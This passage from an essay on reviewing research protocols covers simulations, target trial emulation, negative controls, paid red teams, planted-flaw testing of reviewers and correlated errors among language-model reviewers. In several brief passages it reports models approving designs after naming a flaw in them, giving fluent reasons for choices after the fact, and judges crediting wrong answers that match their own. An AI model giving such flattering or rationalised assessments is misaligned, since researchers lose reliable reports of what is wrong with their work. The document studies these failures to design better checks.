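Models can do much of this work when they use statistical software for the arithmetic. *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (2025) reports a randomised test of PowerGPT, a system that links a language model to such software. People who used it got 94.1% of sample sizes right and took 4.0 minutes on average, compared with 55.4% and 9.3 minutes in the comparison group. Calculating without software is riskier. In *Large language models are comparable with commonly used statistical software*, GPT-5.1 reproduced most results of two meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies, but it deviated substantially in some cases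 and tended to underestimate how much the studies differed. A sample size is simpler to calculate, but there is little reason to take the risk when a model can write and run a few lines of code.

### Describing the ideal trial

Observational studies use data on what people did without being assigned to a treatment. To test such a design, researchers can describe the randomised trial that would answer the same question, called the target trial, and compare the two plans. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026), a software tutorial, credits this method to a 2016 paper by Hernán and Robins.

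*Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps for designing an observational study. Researchers first specify a hypothetical randomised trial: who could enter, which treatments it would compare, how it would assign them, when follow-up would start and end, what it would measure, and how they would analyse the data. They then match each part to the records they have. In a randomised trial, patients qualify, receive their assignment and start follow-up at practically the same time, so these three moments should coincide in the observational study too.

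In the prescription protocol, the three dates don't coincide. Patients enter and start follow-up at month 0, but their group depends on what they do at month 6. No randomised trial could count deaths in the untreated group before assigning anyone to a group, so writing down the target trial exposes the problem without any calculation. Writing the description well takes judgement, but it forces the researchers to give three dates that they might otherwise never compare.

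This kind of fault is common. Hansford and colleagues cite a review of 200 observational drug studies, over 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned dates. They also describe work on a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, in which an analysis with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56. When the researchers imitated an actual trial, they got 1.12, which was compatible with that trial's result.

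Describing the target trial also exposes the mistake of including people who have been taking the treatment for years. An early study of hormone therapy compared women who were already using it with women who were not, and found less heart disease among the users. But women harmed by the therapy early on were less likely to be in the study. A later randomised trial found a higher risk of heart disease in women assigned to start the therapy. When Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the early study's data, comparing women who started the therapy with women who did not, they found a similar increase.

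Sometimes the groups do look alike at the start. Researchers comparing surgery within six months of a cancer diagnosis with no surgery can't tell on the day of diagnosis who will have the operation. They can enter a copy of each patient in each group, and stop following a copy when the patient's treatment no longer fits that group. They then weight the remaining copies to correct for any differences from those that dropped out. A patient who dies in the second month without surgery counts as a death in both groups, so neither group has immortal time.

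Emulating a target trial does not remove confounding. Researchers still have to measure the confounding factors and adjust for them (Fu, 2023, *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data*). If doctors in the prescription study preferred to give the drug to healthier patients, the groups would not be comparable even with perfectly aligned dates.

### Negative controls

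A negative control is a comparison that should show no effect. If an effect appears, something other than the treatment is probably causing it. Unlike a simulation, this test uses real data, so researchers can run it before a study only if they already have suitable records, such as those from earlier years.

One version replaces the outcome. Suppose accidents cause 5% of all deaths in the prescription example, and the heart drug could not plausibly prevent them. The original design would still give a relative risk of 0.39 for fatal accidents, because people who die in an accident before month 6 can't fill a prescription at month 6. An apparent reduction that large in fatal accidents should raise suspicion about the design. Another version replaces the treatment. If the researchers counted patients as treated when they filled a prescription for a skin cream at month 6, the cream would also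 appear to save lives.

In machine learning, researchers can randomly shuffle a dataset's labels, so that there is nothing left to learn, and then run their whole procedure. If accuracy on the test data stays well above chance, information about the test labels has leaked into the training, perhaps because the researchers used the complete dataset to decide which variables to keep. Shuffling the labels is a negative control, as edits unrelated to race would have been in the bias test described earlier.

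Negative controls can detect confounding, leakage and immortal time bias, but only if the same problem affects both the control and the main comparison. If frail patients are less likely to get the drug and more likely to die of heart disease, but no more likely to die in an accident, the result for accidents will show no sign of bias even though the result for heart disease is wrong. Researchers therefore need to say in advance which bias they expect the control to reveal.

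### A small pilot

A pilot runs the real procedure on a few people or test items. Of these tests, it is the best at catching practical failures that nobody would think to simulate, such as patients who misunderstand a question or software that stops before it finishes. It can also reveal some blocked mechanisms and degenerate comparisons. For instance, a language model may answer every question correctly without the memory system under test, or two methods may choose the same answer on all of the first fifty questions.

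A pilot won't expose a flaw that makes the results look good. If the researchers tried out the prescription study on 100 patients, the expected relative risk would still be a misleading 0.39, and they might take a result like that as encouragement.

A pilot is also a weak basis for estimating a treatment effect or even the variation between people. With 20 participants and a normally distributed outcome, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.76 to 1.46 times the observed value. The required sample size grows with the square of the standard deviation, so it could be from 58% to 213% of the number calculated from the pilot.

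Researchers might also use the pilot to choose the hypothesis that looks most promising. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a machine learning protocol, guards against this by keeping the pilot items separate from those in the main study. The researchers may use the pilot to set time limits, estimate how strongly the results depend on one another and test their power simulation, but not to choose the languages, the hypotheses or the direction of the expected effects. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no such rule when they dropped their first hypotheses after small tests.

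### When the simulation contains the same mistake

A simulation tests a design only under the conditions its author thought to include. In the first simulation, patients' health had no influence on who filled the prescription, so starting the follow-up at month 6 fully corrected the design. In a second simulation, the drug still has no effect, but half of the 1,000 patients are robust and die at a rate of 1% a month, while the other half are frail and die at 3%. At month 6, 70% of the surviving robust patients fill the prescription but only 30% of the frail ones do. The corrected design now gives a mortality of 8.8% for the treated and 13.2% for the untreated, a relative risk of 0.67, so the useless drug appears to prevent a third of deaths.

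Blair and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can, deliberately or not, choose inputs that make a design pass any test. They recommend varying the assumptions and basing them on existing data where possible. Critics can then argue about a specific assumption, such as whether healthier patients are more likely to fill the prescription, rather than the design in general.

The simulation may also represent a different study from the one in the protocol. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) proposes checking which brands language models recommend by asking the same question repeatedly. One of its simulations pooled the answers to eight prompts from three models and suggested that a few repetitions would give high power. But an audit might compare only two conditions, with one prompt and one model. When the simulation matched that design, five repetitions per condition gave a power of 0.15 to 0.19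 with the planned test, even for a large effect. The paper now describes the pooled figures as an upper bound.

A language model that has overlooked a flaw in its protocol could easily make this kind of error. Asked to simulate the prescription study, it might assign each patient to the treated or untreated group at month 0 by a coin toss, then let 2% of the survivors in each group die every month. After 12 months, 21.5% of each group would have died, and the model would report that the design is unbiased. The program would run without errors, but its result would apply to a randomised trial instead of the planned study.

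There seems to be no published test of how often models repeat their own design errors in a simulation. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It had AI agents turn written target-trial protocols into programs meant to select the right patients from a hospital database. On the largest of its artificial databases, an adapted version of a system called HealthFlow produced programs that ran in 41 of 48 attempts, but only one attempt gave entirely correct results. Many of the failures were obvious because the program found no patients, but 18 attempts produced a full set of readable results, and 17 of those looked usable but were wrong. Li and colleagues' own system, which gave the agent the relevant local instructions at each stage, got 44 of 48 right. They built both the system and the test, so others may find a smaller advantage, but the HealthFlow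 result is a good reason not to assume that a program that runs also follows the protocol.

Models already write simulations for research. *Fisher-R1* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to create statistics exercises for AI agents. The model drafted a simulation for each statistical method, and the researchers then checked the drafts to fix syntax errors and standardise the names of the settings. Standard methods have textbook examples that a model can follow, but a simulation of a particular protocol also needs a check that patients enter, receive treatment and die in the right order. Fixing the syntax would not reveal an error such as a coin toss at month 0.

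*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) suggests that researchers describe their expectations in ordinary language and have a model generate data that fit or challenge them. This could help people who can't program, and the model may suggest scenarios they hadn't considered. Using a model's answers in place of participants' answers to plan the sample size is riskier. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) cites a study in which models' answers varied much less than people's, so the power formula gave far too small a sample. If the standard deviation of the model's answers were half that of people's, the formula would give only a quarter of the participants needed.

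Writing the simulated world and the analysis as separate programs is one way to keep a design error out of the simulation. The first program should produce only raw records, such as the dates when each patient entered, filled a prescription or died, and should not label anyone as treated. The second program then applies the protocol's rules to those records. In the prescription study, this would reveal the 114 early deaths, because patients who die in month 3 would have no prescription date and the protocol's rule would place them in the untreated group. Ideally, a person or a different model would write the first program from the research question, without seeing the protocol.

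Researchers can also plant an error to test the simulation itself. If they move the start of follow-up from month 6 back to month 0, the relative risk should fall from 1.00 to about 0.39. If it stays at 1.00, the simulation can't detect immortal time bias, so a relative risk of 1.00 under the original protocol isn't evidence that the protocol avoids that bias.

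## Organising a review that looks for failure

Researchers can simulate a problem, such as healthier patients being more likely to fill a prescription, only after someone suspects it. Reviewers can suggest such problems, but how useful their suggestions are depends partly on what the organiser asks for.

### What to ask the reviewers

The organiser should ask for every way the study could mislead before asking for a verdict, since models often name a flaw and then approve the design anyway. Each objection should state what the study would get wrong and how someone could check. Instead of "The sample size may be inadequate", which fits almost any protocol, a reviewer could write "Patients of one clinic resemble one another, so recalculate the power with a correlation of 0.05", which takes a few minutes to confirm.

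Someone then has to answer each objection by changing the design, showing that the objection is wrong, or accepting a more modest claim, and that should probably be a person rather than a model. When Alharbi gave a model the manuscript and two reviews and had it act as editor, its decisions agreed with the conference's in 60.6% of cases. A rule that accepted any paper with an average review score of at least 6 agreed exactly as often. Nothing suggests that the model weighed the objections at all, though it was an old model.

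Reviewers can also divide the work, with one looking only for leakage, for example, and another only for confounding. In Tampered ML, naming the kind of flaw helped models more than telling them only that a flaw existed. With models as reviewers, eight reviews cost little more than one. But eight specialists are also more likely to raise a false alarm than one reviewer. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound design, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. The organiser should therefore tell each specialist explicitly that they may report no flaw, and ask them to say what they checked. The organiser also needs at least one general reviewer for faults that fit none of the eight kinds. No published study seems to compare eight specialists with eight general reviewers on the same protocols.

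Reviewers can also ask what result would make the researchers give up their hypothesis. In the prescription study, the researchers might answer that they would give it up if the relative risk were 1. Reviewers can then ask how likely that result is if the drug does nothing. In the simulation, it almost never occurs, because a useless drug gives a relative risk of about 0.39. In the clinic trial, the researchers might say that they would give up their hypothesis if they found no significant difference. But with 41% power, they would get that result 59% of the time even if the new way of organising care worked as well as they hoped. If the researchers can't name any result that would count against the hypothesis, the comparison may be degenerate or the evaluation circular.

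The organiser should also ask the drafter about every choice that could affect the result, including what the alternatives were, why the drafter rejected them, and where each number comes from. A reply such as "0.01, from a trial of blood pressure care in similar clinics" gives the organiser something to look up. A language model can produce a fluent reason for almost any choice after the fact, so the organiser should give no weight to a reason that nobody can check. Reviewers should write their objections before they see the replies, because models sometimes repeat a flawed proposal's own rationale as evidence.

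Questioning a model about its draft doesn't replace a fresh review, and asking it to look again may do more harm than good. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 short software documents, each with five planted errors, and compared several ways of reviewing them. The scores combine the share of errors found with the share of objections that matched a planted error. Opus scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the conversation where it had written the document, a difference that chance could easily explain. When it reviewed a document a second time in the same conversation, it scored only 21.7%, significantly less than in a new session.

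### Hiding who or what wrote the draft

Organisers can easily remove the author's name, but the evidence that this helps is weak. Hiding authors' names made little difference to how many weaknesses the BMJ's reviewers found. Alharbi gave models the same papers with prestigious affiliations, obscure ones or none, and found no clear effect on scores or error detection. But the models missed most of the errors in every condition, so the result may not apply to better reviewers.

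Hiding from reviewers that a model wrote a draft could still be worthwhile, because some may trust such a draft too much and others may dismiss it unread. It makes sense to tell them after the first round of objections, because a reviewer who knows that a model wrote the clinic protocol has more reason to ask whether anyone has telephoned the clinics.

Hiding the drafter's name from the reviewer doesn't help if both make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because the judge marked their wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. Hiding which model wrote each answer would not have prevented this.

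### Paid critics

According to Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, the psychologist Daniël Lakens proposed in a *Nature* column that researchers recruit a "red team" of outsiders to criticise each phase of a project. The researchers might pay these critics for each error they find, as software companies pay hackers who report security holes.

Lakens and Tiokhin (2020), in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*, describe a trial run in which Nicholas Coles and three co-authors volunteered a psychology manuscript they were about to submit to a journal. The organisers randomly drew five of the 22 people who had expressed interest, to cover different areas of expertise, including statistics and code reproducibility. Each received $200 and had three weeks with the manuscript, data, materials and code. The organisers also promised a donation to charity for every important error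 they found.

The five critics filed 107 reports. A neutral arbiter decided that these contained 18 separate critical issues, five of them major, meaning they might invalidate the conclusions. Two of the major issues were unknown limitations of a key experimental manipulation, and another was an inadequate power analysis. Coles and his co-authors held back the paper and began a new study to address some of the problems.

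The donations came to $660 and brought the total cost of the exercise to $1,660, or $332 for each major error, not counting the time of the arbiter and the authors. The critics said the donations had not motivated them much, so a fixed fee might have been enough.

Lakens and Tiokhin say we can conclude only that a red team is feasible. The critics reviewed one manuscript, and no second group reviewed it for comparison, so nobody knows whether five unpaid referees with the same three weeks would have found as much. The authors had to run a new study, which is a good argument for inviting critics earlier. But these critics read a finished paper, so we don't know how many of the faults they would have found in the plan alone.

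### Review before data collection

Registered reports, which journals review and accept before the research takes place, are the most established way to review a design while the researchers can still change it. *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (Center for Open Science, 2021) describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 similar papers on 19 criteria. The registered reports had higher average ratings on all 19, and substantially higher ones for the rigour of the methods and analysis.

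This was an observational study, and researchers who choose registered reports may already be more careful. The team tried to allow for this by taking half of the comparison papers from the same lead authors. But a high rating for rigour shows only that experts find a design plausible. The centre also promotes registered reports, so independent confirmation would be useful.

Supporters often cite another figure, which appears in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. The paper describes earlier research in which 56% of the main outcomes in 71 registered reports were negative, compared with 4% in 152 ordinary articles from the same journals. This is strong evidence that the format reduces the bias towards publishing positive results, but weak evidence that the studies are sound, because a trial with too few participants will usually have a negative result too.

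Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly in *Many Labs 5*. They took ten psychology replications whose designs the original experimenters had criticised beforehand, revised the protocols, put them through formal peer review, and then ran both the old and the revised versions in several laboratories. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.05 with the revised protocols and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

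Reviewing the protocols evidently did not help reproduce the original findings, but it may still have removed real flaws. If the true effects are close to zero, a sound protocol and a protocol too weak to detect anything will both give results near zero, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. A better test of review would use effects known to exist or protocols with planted flaws.

Once a journal has accepted the plan for a registered report, its editors can't reject the finished paper because of new concerns about the method, as Chambers and Tzavella (2022) explain in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*. This rule keeps disappointing results from influencing the decision, but it also means the journal will publish a study with a flaw that everyone overlooked. Researchers should therefore run their simulations before they submit the plan.

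*Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (SIPS, 2026), a conference presentation on psychology research, describes the evidence as limited and calls for more work on how the reviewing is done. Better evidence may come from *The Registered Revisions Project* (Center for Open Science), in which each participating journal runs a randomised trial of a related policy.

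### Imagining that the study has failed

In a premortem, a method proposed by the psychologist Gary Klein, team members imagine that their project has already failed. Each writes down reasons why before the group discusses them. The idea is that people find it easier to explain a failure than to predict one, and that those who would hesitate to criticise the plan can do so as part of the exercise.

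A study can miss a real effect or report a false one, so its team should do the exercise once for each failure. For the clinic trial, they could first imagine that it found no benefit and that another team later showed the new way of organising care to work. Someone might then ask whether 20 clinics were enough. Next, they could imagine that the trial found a large benefit that turned out to be false, which might lead someone to ask whether the analysis had treated patients of the same clinic as independent.

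There seems to be no published test of whether premortems reveal hidden flaws in study designs written by people or by models. A premortem takes about an hour. Its main limitation is presumably that people can only write down problems they know about, so a team will miss the fact that patients of the same clinic resemble one another if none of its members know this.

### What a checklist leaves out

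A checklist such as SPIRIT 2025 tests whether a protocol is complete, not whether the design is sound. Reviewers can turn the items into tests of soundness by asking a different question about the same part of the protocol:

| Part of the protocol | Is it complete? | Is it sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Does it state what the comparison group receives? | What else differs between the groups? |
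| Outcome | Does it name the variable and the time point? | Could the measure change for another reason? |
| Sample size | Does it give a number and the assumptions? | Does the calculation use the unit that the researchers randomise? |
| Follow-up | Does it give a start and an end? | Could a patient die before qualifying for the treated group? |
| Missing data | Does it name a method? | Who is likely to drop out, and from which group? |

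Official guidance on statistics comes closer to the last column. The US Food and Drug Administration's E9 guidance covers, among other things, how to deal with many outcomes and which patients to include in the analysis. Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan (2025), in *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments*, had GPT-4o apply it to 15 real trial protocols, with a median of 178 pages of documents per trial. GPT-4o also extracted basic facts, 95% of which matched the protocols. It identified the disease, treatment and comparison group in all 15 trials and the sample size in 14, missing a planned sample of 34,000 people in the other.

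In an example from the instructions for extracting sample size, GPT-4o was to enter "20; 1000" for a trial with 20 clusters and 1,000 participants. The clinic trial is the same size. A model that entered those numbers for it would be marked accurate even if it missed that the trial had 41% power.

Shin and colleagues describe GPT-4o's evaluations of the statistical plans as clear and organised, with some limits to their accuracy in context. But they had two models, GPT-4o itself and Grok 3, grade these evaluations. They also planted no flaws, so they could not count what GPT-4o missed.

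Two of the same researchers took part in a later pilot, Waikar, Bhat and Ramanathan (2026), *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Evaluating Regulatory Compliance of Drug Information*. Their system looked up relevant passages of the E9 guidance before it assessed a protocol. Two of the authors checked its comments against the guidance and reported that its findings agreed with their own review. The system assessed only one protocol, for a small tuberculosis trial, and the agreement shows little about flaws that both the system and the authors may have missed. Both studies support using models to find and summarise the relevant parts of a long protocol, but neither shows that a protocol is sound when a model rates it as compliant with the guidance.

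### Planting flaws to test the reviewers

An organisation that reviews many protocols can measure its reviewers' false approval rate by slipping in designs with known flaws. Suppose a reviewer finds all 20 planted flaws. If the reviewer's true chance of missing such a flaw is p, the chance of finding all 20 is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A perfect score is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a reviewer who misses up to about 14% of such flaws. Tighter limits take many more tests:

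| Planted flaws, all found | Share the reviewer might still miss (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the reviewer finds only 18 of the 20, the bound rises to 28%.

These bounds apply only to flaws like the planted ones, so a test with twenty sample size errors doesn't measure how well the review catches leakage. Mistakes that an organisation discovered too late in its own past studies are a good source of flaws to plant, because its reviewers have already missed them once. To make a test item, someone takes a design that has passed every other check, changes a few words and records what is now wrong. A second person then confirms that a reader could find the flaw from the protocol alone.

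Marking the reviews needs care. Song's software could credit a reviewer who named the right line of a document but misdescribed the problem. Alharbi counted an error as found only if the review identified both its location and its nature. Alharbi used a model to do the marking and agreed with 92.1% of the 63 decisions he rechecked.

The organisation should mix unaltered designs with those containing planted flaws, to measure the false rejection rate. Human reviewers should know that some protocols contain planted flaws, but not which ones. Someone has to keep a register of the altered protocols so that none goes into use. Tests of model reviewers have to be repeated whenever the developer releases a new version or the organiser rewrites the instructions.

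### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Planting known flaws in a protocol tests how well a reviewer finds them. To estimate how many flaws are left in a particular protocol, the organiser can have two reviewers work separately and then check how many of the flaws found by one were also found by the other. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next.

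Suppose the first reviewer finds 6 flaws, the second finds 5, and 3 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 3 of the first reviewer's 6, or half. If that reviewer also found half of all the flaws in the protocol, then 5 is half of the total, which must be 10. In general,

estimated total = flaws found by the first × flaws found by the second / flaws found by both

Here the estimated total is 6 × 5/3 = 10 flaws. Together the reviewers found 6 + 5 − 3 = 8 different flaws, so about 2 have not been found.

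With such small numbers, the estimate is very rough. If the reviewers had shared 2 flaws, it would be 15, with 6 unfound. If they had shared 4, it would be 7.5, with almost none unfound. False alarms would also distort the estimate. If each reviewer added two mistaken objections of their own, the formula would give 8 × 7/3, or about 19, so someone has to confirm the flaws before counting them. The method also needs two general reviewers, because specialists who look for different kinds of flaw will find none in common, and the formula would then divide by zero.

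The most serious problem is that two reviewers may overlook the same things. The more their findings overlap, the fewer missed flaws the estimate implies, even if both reviewers missed the same ones. Suppose a protocol has ten flaws, six that any trained reader could spot and four that depend on a fact neither reviewer knows. The first reviewer finds all six obvious flaws and the second finds five of them. They have five in common, so the estimated total is 6 × 5/5 = 6. The reviewers have already found six, so they seem to have found everything, although four flaws remain.

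Song's experiment shows how far off this estimate can be, because the number of planted errors is known. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The formula gives 56 × 64/35, or about 102 errors. Since the two models found 85 between them, an organiser would conclude that about 17 were left, when there were actually 65. The estimate of remaining errors would be almost three quarters too low, even though the models came from different companies. The count of matches is approximate because nobody checked the marking by hand. The documents were also about software rather than study designs.

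A low estimate is therefore no reason to stop looking. A high estimate is more useful if the objections are genuine, because it shows that two reviewers have still missed a lot.

### How far models make the same errors

Kim and colleagues measured shared errors among more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When two models in a set of 71 both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, tested on questions with more answer choices, such pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

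More accurate models had more errors in common. Using models from different companies reduced this overlap only slightly. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points in the first set and about 7 in the second.

Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how often models make the same errors, because the models can all pick the same tempting wrong answer. A reviewer who misses a flaw has no such answer to pick. Song's data are closer to a review, and they show a weaker but real overlap in the errors two models missed. If the models had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96 of the 150 between them, but they found 85.

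Using a different model for the second review still worked better than using the same one again. Opus and GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7%. But GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. Opus scored highest on program code, even though it had written the code, but every reviewer from another company outscored it on written tutorials. A protocol is more like a tutorial than like code, so this result modestly supports having a different model review it.

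Because reviewers can share errors, it is also safer for the organiser to collect and check every objection than to act only on those that most reviewers raise. Under a majority rule, the one reviewer who sees a hidden flaw will be outvoted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models answer legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

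That means a lot of checking, and reviewers' severity labels are a poor guide to what deserves attention. In Song's experiment, models from other companies called 70% of their correct findings major or critical, but also 55% of the findings that matched no planted error. Some of those may still have been real errors.

Two reviewers of different kinds should share fewer blind spots than two language models, though even that isn't certain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a different type of AI judge made many of the same errors as language models. Human reviewers may add more variety. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites software-testing research in which the errors of model-written tests were tightly clustered, while human errors were widely spread. For a clinic trial, a statistician who has run one is probably a better second reviewer than another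 model. A simulation is also a useful check, because its result doesn't depend on how convincing the protocol sounds.

### From cheap checks to costly ones

The cheapest checks should come first, so that nobody pays an expert to find a mistake in arithmetic. A sensible order is:

1. Recalculate the sample size and write down what result would refute the hypothesis. This takes minutes.
2. Have a model from another company list objections in a new session, with a separate request for each kind of flaw. The model needs minutes, but a person may need hours to go through the list.
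3. Question the drafter about the source of each number, and hold a premortem with the people who will run the study.
4. Simulate the design, including the problems that the reviewers have raised.
5. Ask a specialist who had no part in the design to review it, with the simulation at hand.
6. Hire several critics, or submit the plan as a registered report. This takes weeks or months.

If any step finds a fatal flaw, reviewers can skip the later ones. After each repair, someone should repeat the recalculation and rerun any existing simulation, because a change to one section can contradict another. For example, the clinic protocol might have started as a sound trial that randomised 1,000 individual patients, until somebody decided to randomise clinics instead and didn't update the sample size.

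How thorough the review should be depends on how serious a failure would be. For a machine learning experiment that takes an afternoon, the first two steps and a small pilot are usually enough. For a survey that costs thousands of dollars, it is worth adding a simulation. A clinical trial should go through independent review by specialists, and for the most expensive trials, paying critics can easily be worth the money.

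An obvious objection is that all this takes longer than writing the protocol by hand, so the model has saved nothing. For a small study, that may well be true. The value of a check is roughly

chance that the design is unsound × chance that the check catches it × cost of the failed study

If one design in five is unsound and a check catches half of the flawed ones, the check is worth up to a tenth of what a failed study costs. That comes to $50 for a $500 experiment, $1,000 for a $10,000 survey and $200,000 for a $2 million trial. A red team at $1,660 would be worth paying for on the trial but not on the survey. These rates are illustrative, because nobody knows how often models' protocols are unsound. If only one design in fifty were unsound, each check would be worth a tenth as much.

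The organiser also has to count the time spent on false alarms against the review. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper in Litvak's experiment, and at five minutes each, assessing them would take more than four hours per paper.

But not all the time spent checking should be counted against the model's draft, because protocols by human experts have serious faults too. Most of these checks would be worth doing whoever wrote the protocol, so only the extra ones reduce the time the draft saved. There will be some extra ones. A researcher who writes a sample size section by hand has to find a value for the correlation within clinics, and may learn in the process why it matters. When a model writes the section, that work moves to the review. If the researcher would have to reconstruct the reason for every choice, it may be quicker to write the protocol without the model and then use the model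 to look for objections.
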